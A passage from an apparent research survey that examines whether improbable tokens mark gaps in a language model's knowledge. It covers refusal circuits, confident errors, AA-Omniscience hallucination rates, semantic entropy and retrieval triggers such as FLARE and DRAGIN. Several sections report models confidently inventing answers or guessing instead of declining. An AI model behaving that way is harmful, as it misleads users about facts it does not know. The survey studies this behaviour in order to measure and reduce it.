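They used 100 questions about unknown entities and the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, which refuses some of these questions without any intervention. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100% and also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly, though in one example the model invented an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had refused before. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

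The features also affect how the model recalls facts. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions, and some of them copy facts from a name to the position where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names.

This signal appears on the last token of a name, which is often in the question, while DIT scores only the tokens of the answer. The model's answers also do not fully reflect the signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

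They found another feature, in an older Gemma chat model, that predicted errors before the model began its answer. Its AUROC was 0.732 on questions the model did not refuse to answer, about the same as Nguyen found for other small models' token probabilities on trivia. In ordinary text, this feature activates on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire.

*Entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post, describes a related mechanism that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which known-entity features suppress a default refusal. "Can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question. If the question is which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name is unfamiliar, so nothing suppresses these features and the model apologizes. If the question is about Michael Jordan, the known-entity features suppress them and the model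 answers "basketball". Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, and weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes made it sound unsure.

The mechanism responds to familiar names, so it can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name had partly activated the known-entity features, and suppressing those features led the model to refuse. In a similar case from the forum post, Gemma 2 2B places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and steering also works there, although the model's answer is wrong.

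These experiments reveal only part of the mechanism. The interventions on Claude had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features did not make Claude refuse the Jordan question.

### How much hidden states add

Even if knowledge awareness can be read inside a model, recent results suggest that hidden states add little to the output for predicting whether an answer is right. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured the gain from adding hidden states to a predictor based on the output. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a fixed knowledge base, it rose by at most 0.004, but the output-based predictor was already close to perfect on that task.

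*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared how well hidden states and simple features of the question, such as its category, predict whether the model's answer is correct. Hidden states did 2.4 percentage points better over all questions and 2.5 points worse on obscure ones, both within the noise. They did encode whether the model would refuse or make something up. The paper's explanation is that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so some internal state must represent that decision, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

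The evidence is mixed on whether a model's hidden states hold more information than its output. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a simple linear model, trained on the hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated statistics better than the language model's written answer did, especially for less common statistics. *Correctness Is a Direction*, an early version of a paper by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), also reported a clear advantage for hidden states over token probabilities, but the paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

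If the output already contains most of the available information about correctness, DIT loses little by using output probabilities. But these studies predict whether a whole answer is right, and they do not show that a single improbable token marks a missing fact.

### Errors made with high confidence

A model can also make confident errors on questions it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly on every one of several attempts, then asked them again in slightly different settings. In one, the user writes like a child who needs help with a school project. In another, two students take a test, and the prompt contains small deliberate mistakes. The researchers kept the cases where the model now answered incorrectly.

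They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the runner-up and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold $t$ that minimized

$$\#\{\text{wrong answers above } t\} + \#\{\text{right answers below } t\},$$

using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Even with this threshold, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. The models were Mistral, Llama and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma gave similar results.

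Instruction tuning made Mistral more confident in its wrong answers. In the child setting, about 20% of the base model's wrong answers had a first-token probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's wrong answers had one above 0.9.

Simhi and colleagues found that the sets of confident errors from the two settings overlapped more than expected by chance. For Llama on TriviaQA, the errors common to both sets made up 27% of all errors in either, compared with 4% for same-sized random sets of wrong answers.

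These cases contradict DIT's premise. If a model gives the first token of a wrong answer a probability above 0.9, the first token of the correct answer must be below 0.1, unless both answers start with the same token. In a reference text, the correct token would be a candidate for a pause, even though the model had reliably produced that answer under another prompt. Its low likelihood would reflect the model's failure to use knowledge it has.

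The rates probably overstate how common such errors are in ordinary use, because Simhi and colleagues chose prompts that provoke them. They also left out questions the model could not answer in the first place, so the results do not show how often a model is confident about a fact it never learned.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, covers the questions that Simhi and colleagues left out. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which test both recall and the recognition of knowledge gaps. A model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often it guesses instead:

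$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions not answered correctly}}.$$

When Artificial Analysis launched the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a revised version without the questions that had become too easy or were already public.

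OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in accuracy on the revised test, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so it does not show whether a model guesses or declines when it does not know the answer.

The hallucination rate does show this, but a model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an overall score of 43, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined only about 9%, so it answered roughly 73% of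 the questions it did not get right instead of declining them.

Scoring rules help explain such behavior. As Kalai and colleagues point out in an argument that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take up, most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, so guessing is always worth it. If a wrong answer costs a point, as in AA-Omniscience's overall score, a guess earns

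$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

and the model should decline whenever $p$ is below 0.5.

The hallucination rate measures what a model writes, not the probabilities it assigns. A model that has learned to answer every question will write its most likely answer even if that answer has a probability of only 0.1. Claude Fable 5.1, with a rate of 73%, could therefore have assigned low probabilities to tokens in most of its wrong answers. MiniCPM5-1B's rate of 1% doesn't necessarily mean that its probabilities are better at showing what it does not know.

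## Improbable tokens that reveal no ignorance

A model that knew every fact and method in a solution would still assign low probability to some of the solution's tokens. The writer might have used a less common synonym, taken the steps in an unexpected order or made a mistake. DIT ranks tokens only by probability, so it can insert pauses before these tokens just as it can before a fact the model never learned.

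### Several wordings for one meaning

A language model assigns probability to strings, so the probability of an answer is split among the different ways of wording it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studies this effect in multiple-choice questions. In one question, about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, the right option is "whirlpool bath", but much of the model's probability goes to "bathtub", which is not on the list. When the question was which nation in North America has the most people, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

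A small change in wording can greatly change a phrase's probability. GPT-3 gave a log-probability of about −16 to the explanation that a bar closed because "it was 3 AM", and about −20 to "it was 3:30AM", which makes the second roughly 55 times less probable. Holtzman and colleagues then measured the probability of the statement that the bar closed, given each explanation. The log-probability was about −12 both times, because the model was now predicting the same words.

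Their remedy compares each answer with how common it is in that kind of sentence:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})},$$

where $x$ is the question and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short generic prompt, such as the word "because". On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%.

Competition between wordings may not explain the whole gain. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, reversing the questions removes the competition. Averaged over eight model sizes, this raised accuracy only from 71.9% to 72.7%, while the corrected score reached 74.8% on the original questions. The reversed questions may also have read less naturally. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes that competition cannot change the model's choice if the probability on unlisted strings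 is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In DIT, even a small probability on a synonym lowers the reference token's score.

Semantic entropy deals with synonyms by adding up the probabilities of all answers that mean the same thing. If $c$ is a group of such answers, then

$$P(c) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s), \qquad H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c P(c) \log P(c).$$

Suppose a model is asked to name a long upholstered seat, and it gives "sofa" a probability of 0.50, "couch" 0.38, "settee" 0.10 and "bench" 0.02. The entropy over words is 1.48 bits, but grouping the three synonyms into one meaning, with a probability of 0.98, reduces it to 0.14 bits. If the reference answer is "settee", the loss on that word is 2.30 nats, while the loss on its meaning is only 0.02 nats. DIT could still put a pause before "settee", even though the model gives almost all its probability to the correct meaning.

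Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, estimated semantic entropy by sampling ten answers to each question and grouping answers that implied each other. Across 30 combinations of model and task, including mathematical word problems, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wordings. Differences in wording therefore hid part of the signal, but the ungrouped measure still did better than chance.

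Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one example, a model sometimes gave the full date a television service launched and sometimes only the year. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly reported uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also objects that sequence probabilities can be very sensitive to small changes in the model.

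In longer texts, samples can also differ in meaning when the model is unsure only which fact to state first. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of resampling a sentence of a biography, where one sample might describe the person's family and the next their profession. Grouping by meaning cannot combine these sentences, even if the model knows both facts, so the researchers had to turn each claim into questions and measure the entropy of the answers.

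### Several legitimate ways to go on

The same kind of choice comes up at the start of nearly every step in a worked solution. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured entropy at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving competition problems. Entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64% of tokens and above 0.672 for only 20%. If these figures are in nats, 0.672 is close to the entropy of an even choice between two tokens.

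The tokens with the lowest average entropy mostly completed a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression. Those with the highest, such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", often linked one part of the reasoning to the next. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because different choices lead to different lines of reasoning. Making the model's choices less random at these tokens reduced accuracy much more than doing so at other tokens.

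They then tested whether reinforcement learning needs the other tokens. A program scored the model's solutions by checking the final answers. One version of the training updated the model on every token, and the other only on the 20% with the highest entropy. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Base model | All tokens | Highest-entropy 20% |
|---|---|---|
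| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter model did much worse when trained on only the other 80% of tokens. The largest gain was 11 points, for the 32-billion-parameter model on the 2025 AIME. That is about three more of the contest's 30 problems solved, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

The improvement over ordinary training has not replicated well. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, reran the method on two models. In the comparison closest to the original, the method scored 55.9% with Qwen3-14B, while a similar method that used all tokens scored 56.2%. With Qwen2.5-32B, both scored 51.5%. In a second setup, where every update used freshly generated solutions, the method beat a simpler baseline by 0.1 and 2.2 points. Leaving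 out four fifths of the tokens seems to do little harm, but the larger gains may depend on the training setup.

Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning acts mainly on uncertain tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70.3% of the change in a model's predictions, though it examined only 2,048 tokens from mathematics problems.

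This is some support for paying special attention to uncertain tokens, even when the model isn't missing a fact. A model can know several methods and still benefit from learning which one tends to work. But reinforcement learning compares the outcomes of different choices. DIT trains the model to reproduce the single choice made in a reference solution, even though another might have worked equally well.

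*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most high-entropy tokens only varied the phrasing, while fewer than 10% served to plan the solution. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) found words with the same stem at both high and low entropy, so a token's entropy depends on the context as well as the word.

Huang and colleagues compared the highest-entropy 1% of generated tokens with the lowest-probability 1%. Line breaks and common terms such as "sqrt" and "times" dominated the high-entropy set. The low-probability set, which is closer to what DIT selects, often contained "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", along with stray line breaks and other formatting debris. These words may begin a new line of reasoning, but they do not state facts. The model generated this text, so the proportions could differ in reference solutions.

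*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives a more controlled test of how having several valid answers affects confidence scores. It uses 539 questions, each in three versions. One version has a single right answer, another accepts any of several, and the third is too vague to answer. For example, the second version might ask for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The model then has to split its probability among the valid answers, even if it knows them all.

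The study tested 16 confidence measures on five models. It scored each measure by how well it ranked answers by correctness, from 0 for random to 1 for perfect. When questions had several valid answers, the average score for the probability of the whole answer fell from 0.580 to 0.417, although the models were about as accurate as before. Semantic entropy fell by almost as much, from 0.589 to 0.429, because it groups answers by meaning, and valid answers with different meanings stay in separate groups. On Qwen2.5-14B, however, seven of the 16 measures did slightly better with several valid answers.

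On the vague questions, by contrast, the models usually settled on one interpretation and answered it with high confidence, so a reference text based on another interpretation would look improbable. Requests for a random choice can have the same result, as with GPT-4.1's die rolls. When Toney-Wails and Wails told a DeepSeek model to pick a playing card uniformly at random, it gave its chosen card an average probability of 0.994, which left 0.006 for the other 51 combined.

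Low confidence is a better sign of ignorance when the model has little room for such choices. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) found that entropy predicted errors much better on questions that needed little or no reasoning, and concluded that entropy mainly detects missing knowledge. DIT's premise is therefore more plausible for short factual answers than for the worked solutions Kim, Kim and Thorne tested it on.

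### The writer's habits and mistakes

Some low probabilities arise because the reference author writes differently from the model. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability two reasoning models gave to different words right after a paragraph break. Both models were probably built on Qwen2.5-32B but trained further in different ways. The table shows the average probabilities, in percent, for solutions that reached the right answer.

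| First word of the paragraph | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Therefore | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| First | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| I | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Alternatively | 3.7 | 7.8 |

Each of these ordinary openings gets only a few percent on average, and the two models favor different ones. At 2.5%, "First" would have a loss of 3.7 nats. Its usual loss where it occurs is probably lower, because the averages include many places where it would not fit. Hwang and colleagues also found that the openings associated with right and wrong answers depended on the training method but hardly changed between models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. This suggests these openings reflect the style of the training text more than the model's ability.

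Names and formatting can also be improbable without revealing ignorance, as the answer marker in the duck-egg example showed. A model cannot predict with certainty what a writer will name a new character, or whether an answer will end in "3 AM" or "3:00 a.m."

A mistake in the reference text is the clearest example of an improbable token that reveals no ignorance. Suppose a solution says that 17 × 6 is 112, but the model gives the correct result, 102, a probability of 0.97. "112" would then be among the least likely tokens because the model is right about the product. DIT would put a pause before "112" and train the model to predict the mistake, while Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning would give the token little weight.

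### Separating what is knowable from what is not

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty correspond to two parts of a model's expected loss. If $P^*$ is the distribution that a fully informed predictor would assign to the next token in the same context, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P^*}\big[-\log P_\theta(y)\big] = H(P^*) + D_{\text{KL}}(P^* \,\|\, P_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(P^*)$ is the aleatoric part. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the epistemic part, which better knowledge could remove. It is zero when the model's distribution equals $P^*$. When a model does not know which of two teams won a match, the resulting loss is all divergence. A perfectly informed model still has a loss on a free choice among ten words, and that loss is all entropy. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) states that neither log-likelihood nor token entropy alone can separate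 the two parts, which supports Galashov and colleagues' objection to DIT.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger model as a stand-in for $P^*$, which nobody knows for ordinary text. In its example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, "Sweden", so uncertainty there is epistemic. Many continuations are natural after "Vänern is", so uncertainty at that point need not be epistemic.

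They ran Meta's LLaMA models on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended. They took tokens where the 7-billion-parameter model had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits and measured the entropy of a larger model, with 30 or 65 billion parameters, on the same tokens. If the larger model's entropy was near zero, they counted the smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic. If the larger model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, they counted the uncertainty as roughly aleatoric. The tokens on which only the larger model was confident tended to be dates, people and technical terms.

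A linear probe on the smaller model's hidden states then predicted the category with an AUROC of 0.93 in the comparison with the 65-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's entropy reached only 0.54, partly because the tokens were chosen to have similar entropy. The probe scored 0.79 on code and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums without retraining. The smaller model's hidden states therefore contain information, missing from its entropy, about whether a token is knowable.

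These figures come from a simplified task, which used equal numbers of tokens from the two categories and left out tokens where the larger model's entropy fell between them. When Ahdritz and colleagues included the intermediate tokens, accuracy fell from about 85% to 75%. The entropies of small and large models are strongly correlated across ordinary text, so a larger model is often uncertain where the smaller one is. Some of that shared uncertainty is aleatoric, but some may be ignorance common to both models.

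The probe also does not directly test DIT's rule, because its categories depend on entropy rather than on the reference token. The experiment would exclude a token such as "midnight" after "Once upon a", since the smaller model's entropy is too low there.

*Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) used an ensemble, a group of models that make separate predictions. If $\bar{P}$ is the average of $M$ predictions $P_m$, then

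$$H(\bar{P}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(P_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_{\text{KL}}(P_m \,\|\, \bar{P}).$$

Averaging the models' entropies estimates the aleatoric part, and their disagreement estimates the epistemic part. Suppose two models each give the same two tokens a probability of 0.5. Their averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If each model is instead certain of a different one of those tokens, the averaged prediction is the same, but the uncertainty is all epistemic.

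Epistemic uncertainty correlated more strongly with a token's loss than with its entropy, while aleatoric uncertainty correlated more strongly with entropy. This favors DIT's use of log-likelihood over entropy. But the correlation does not mean that a particular high-loss token marks a gap in the model's knowledge. Models trained on similar text may also agree because they all lack the same fact.

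Other recent work mostly concerns whole answers or classifications. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty fairly well in text classification. On restaurant reviews, its aleatoric score had a correlation of 0.78 with disagreement among human annotators, while its epistemic score tracked the model's errors. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sorted uncertain answers by whether the question was ambiguous or the model lacked knowledge. Clarifying the questions reduced uncertainty most in the ambiguous group, as expected, but in one comparison it also reduced uncertainty by about a fifth in the group labelled as knowledge gaps. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) works on individual tokens and uses how the candidates relate in meaning to isolate epistemic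 uncertainty.

### Tests for a single improbable token

Three tests could help show whether an improbable reference token marks a gap in the model's knowledge. One groups the model's possible continuations by meaning, another scores the token with a stronger model, and the third adds the relevant fact to the context. The table shows whether the reference token (or, in the grouping test, its meaning) should have a high or low probability if each test works perfectly.

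| Reason for the low probability | Grouped by meaning | Stronger model | Fact supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown birthday | Low | High | High |
| Uncommon synonym, such as "settee" | High | Low | Low |
| Free choice of the next step | Low | Low | Low |
| Writer's mistake, such as 17 × 6 = 112 | Low | Low | Low |

To group by meaning, one could cut the reference solution just before the token, have the model complete the sentence ten times, and count how many completions mean the same as the original. This would identify synonyms and many differences in style. It would miss free choices because two good next steps can have different meanings, as the results with several valid answers show. It would also be of little use for a model that makes the same mistake every time, which Farquhar and colleagues name as a limit of semantic entropy.

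Comparison with a stronger model helps identify free choices, since they should be hard for that model to predict too. But the stronger model may lack the same fact, which makes a real gap look like a free choice. It may also have memorized the reference text, a risk with published training sets such as GSM8K, and then even arbitrary wording looks knowable. The comparison is especially misleading if the stronger model wrote the solutions, as in Diao and colleagues' experiments, because it will tend to assign high probability to its own style. Rho-1's reference model has a related weakness, since it assigns higher probability to text that resembles its training data.

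The most direct test is to supply the fact in a hint, but the hint must not simply give the model the next word to copy. Telling it that the writer is about to say "settee" would raise that token's probability without showing that any knowledge was missing. The hint should state the fact in different words or in a separate document. Even then, a higher probability would not prove that the model had never learned the fact, because a hint might also help a model use a fact it has learned. Simhi and colleagues found that models can fail to use facts they give reliably under other prompts.

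Ahdritz and colleagues tried an automatic version that does not need the true fact. For each of the model's most likely next tokens, they gave it the prompt completed with that token, then a marker for a new document, then the original prompt again. They hypothesized that a model that lacks a fact would adopt the suggested token, while one that faces a free choice would remain uncertain. The method reached an AUROC of about 0.7 with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, but was barely better than chance with Pythia, another family of open models. In one comparison, removing the document marker lowered AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56.

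All three tests take more computation than DIT's single scoring pass. The grouping test alone would require 50 generations per training example if it used ten continuations from just before each of five selected tokens. It would still be feasible to run the tests on a few hundred tokens that DIT selects and a few hundred random ones, which would give a rough estimate of how often DIT inserts pauses where the model lacks knowledge.

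## Looking up facts where token probability is low

If improbable tokens show what a language model does not know, looking up facts at those tokens should help more than looking them up elsewhere. Researchers can test this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents that match a query and adds them to the model's prompt. The simplest systems search once, using the user's question as the query. Others search repeatedly as the model writes, and some of these use token probabilities to decide when to search.

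### FLARE

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced the best-known system of this kind, FLARE. Kim, Kim and Thorne cite it for both of DIT's first two premises. FLARE builds an answer one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without retrieved documents.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least $\theta$, the draft stands.
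3. Otherwise, FLARE turns the draft into a query and searches.
4. The model rewrites the sentence with the new documents in its prompt.

With $\theta = 0$ FLARE never searches, and with $\theta = 1$ it searches for every sentence.

A mistake in the draft can make the search return the wrong pages, for example if the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania instead of the University of Delaware. FLARE therefore either deletes tokens whose probability is below a second threshold, $\beta$, from the query, or has another model turn each improbable phrase into a question, such as which university Biden attended. The two versions did about equally well.

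Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with GPT-3.5 on up to 500 examples from each of four datasets. 2WikiMultihopQA contains questions that require combining two facts, such as why the founder of Versus died. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pear would sink in water. ASQA has ambiguous questions that need long answers, and in WikiAsp the task is to summarize a topic. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, except for WikiAsp, where it shows a factual consistency score.

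| When the system searches | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA | WikiAsp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 47.1 |
| Once, at the start | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 | 52.4 |
| Every 16 tokens | 43.2 | 71.2 | 39.9 | 51.8 |
| Every sentence | 39.0 | 71.0 | 39.9 | 52.6 |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 | 53.4 |

FLARE scored best on all four datasets, though its lead was small on ASQA and WikiAsp. It brought no significant gain on two other datasets, one of short dialogue replies and one of open-ended questions.

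The comparison changes the query as well as the timing. The two fixed schedules search with text the model has already written, while FLARE searches with the sentence it is about to write. When the system searched at every sentence of 2WikiMultihopQA, switching from the previous sentence to the upcoming one raised accuracy from 39.0% to 48.8%. Deleting improbable tokens from the query raised it to 51.0%. These two changes account for FLARE's entire 12-point lead over searching at every sentence, so none of that lead can be attributed to better timing.

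Choosing when to search mainly reduced the number of searches. As $\theta$ was raised, accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA levelled off once FLARE searched for about 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell when FLARE searched for more than 50%, so it helped not to search for sentences whose tokens all had high probability. Jiang and colleagues did not try searching for the same number of sentences chosen at random.

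Deleting improbable tokens from the query helps, which suggests that these tokens are wrong or misleading more often than others. But FLARE scores the model's own draft, so this result may not apply to the reference tokens that DIT scores.

FLARE is also weak support for DIT's second premise because Jiang and colleagues assumed it instead of testing it. They write that low probability often indicates a lack of knowledge, and cite Kadavath and colleagues and Varshney and colleagues. Kim, Kim and Thorne also cite both groups.

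### Which uncertain tokens call for a search

Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, argue that an uncertain token calls for a search only if it carries meaning and influences later text. Their system, DRAGIN, scores each token the model generates by

$$S_i = H_i \cdot a_{\max}(i) \cdot s_i,$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy, $a_{\max}(i)$ is the most attention any later token pays to token $i$ in the last layer, and $s_i$ is 0 for very common words such as "the" and 1 for all others. When a score passes a threshold, DRAGIN cuts the answer off at that token, searches, and lets the model continue from there. The query consists of the earlier words to which the token attends most.

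With Llama 2 13B, DRAGIN answered 30.4% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly, compared with 27.0% for a fixed schedule that searched at every sentence and 22.4% for FLARE. FLARE's advantage over the fixed schedule disappeared with this model. FLARE also searched less often, 1.6 times per question compared with 2.6 for DRAGIN and 3.1 for the fixed schedule.

Su and colleagues then tested only the timing of searches by giving every method the same kind of query, the last complete sentence. On IIRC, a reading comprehension test, Llama 2 13B scored 12.8% with FLARE's trigger, which searches at improbable tokens. This was worse than the 16.8% it scored with no search at all. It scored 15.5% when it searched at fixed token intervals, 17.1% when it searched at every sentence, and 18.7% with DRAGIN's trigger.

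Their results for another model, Vicuna 13B, raise doubts about the baselines. In the main IIRC comparison, FLARE made 0.335 searches per question, and its accuracy was 11.7%, compared with 17.5% without search. At most about a third of the questions involved a search, so to cause this drop, searching would have had to make nearly every correct answer among them wrong. More likely, the version without search differed in some other way, such as the prompt.

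A trigger that reacts to one token may also come too late. Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, had three experts examine 100 examples from 2WikiMultihopQA. In 33% of them, DRAGIN had already written something false before it searched. Li and colleagues' method, ETC, reacts to sudden changes in entropy, measured by the second difference:

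$$\Delta^2 H_i = H_{i+2} - 2H_{i+1} + H_i.$$

ETC smooths the second differences of entropy and searches when their size passes a threshold. Entropies of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4 give a second difference of 1.0, while three equal entropies give zero, however high they are. ETC searched too late in 22% of the examples. Its average score over four datasets with Llama 2 7B was 34.4%, compared with 30.7% for DRAGIN and 23.6% for FLARE. Across models, it searched 1.29 times per question, compared with 3.31 for DRAGIN and 1.59 for FLARE. ETC builds queries in the same way as DRAGIN, so its advantage over DRAGIN comes from timing.

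The experts also judged 95% of DRAGIN's searches and 79% of ETC's to be redundant. Li and colleagues define a search as redundant if the model could have answered correctly without it. The high percentages are hard to reconcile with that definition, because accuracy without search was at most 17% on this dataset. The experts may have counted every search that failed to improve the answer as redundant.

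### Better than chance at the same cost

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether triggers detect missing knowledge. It ran 35 methods with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets and measured how well each method separated questions the model could answer without search from those it could not. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

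| Signal | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Average token entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

FLARE and DRAGIN were close to chance, while the plain entropy of the model's answer did moderately well. The most uncertain token alone was nearly as informative as the average over all tokens, which gives some support to methods that target the most uncertain tokens.

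DRAGIN was nevertheless among the most accurate methods on several datasets. On 2WikiMultihopQA it scored 45.6%, compared with 37.4% for one search per question and 37.8% for a trigger based on average entropy. But DRAGIN searched 2.9 times per question, while the entropy trigger searched at most once. Repeated searching helps with questions that need several facts, even if the trigger is poor at detecting which facts are missing.

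A fair test therefore holds the number of searches fixed. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?*, did this for three small models. For each question, they define the usefulness of a search as

$$u = \text{correct with search} - \text{correct without search},$$

which is 1 if the search fixes a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a right one, and 0 otherwise. If a trigger picks a share $\rho$ of the questions, its advantage over random picking is $\rho\,(\bar{u}_{\text{picked}} - \bar{u}_{\text{all}})$, where the bars denote averages.

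On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 15.4% of questions correctly without search and 43.4% when it always searched. When it searched for half the questions, choosing them at random gave 27.9%, choosing those whose answers contained the least confident tokens gave 32.7%, and using an oracle that knew where search would help gave 45.9%. Choosing by token confidence achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over random choice.

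By the formula, the 4.8-point advantage means that searching improved a net 37 or 38 of every 100 questions the trigger picked, compared with 28 of every 100 overall. The trigger was worth using even though fewer than half of the questions it picked went from wrong to right. Since a trigger can be useful despite many false alarms, this result does not show that low confidence reliably marks a gap in the model's knowledge. A search that changes nothing does not prove that there was no gap either, because the documents may not have contained the fact.

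On the other two datasets, the same trigger scored only about one point above the midpoint between the scores for never searching and always searching. A trigger that used simple features of the question, and no model probabilities, did better on both. Dhole (2025) reported more favorable results for uncertainty measures in *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?*, where the best ones nearly halved the number of searches for long answers while only slightly reducing accuracy.

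Besides using more computation, searching can turn right answers into wrong ones. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it fixed 15.9% of the small Qwen model's answers but spoiled 8.8%. Qian and colleagues checked by hand 60 answers from their experiments that searching seemed to have spoiled. It had in fact spoiled 52 of them, mostly because the model had made a faulty comparison or switched to the wrong person or thing. More generally, the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) identifies irrelevant or conflicting documents as a source of uncertainty.

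### Replacing probabilities with corpus statistics

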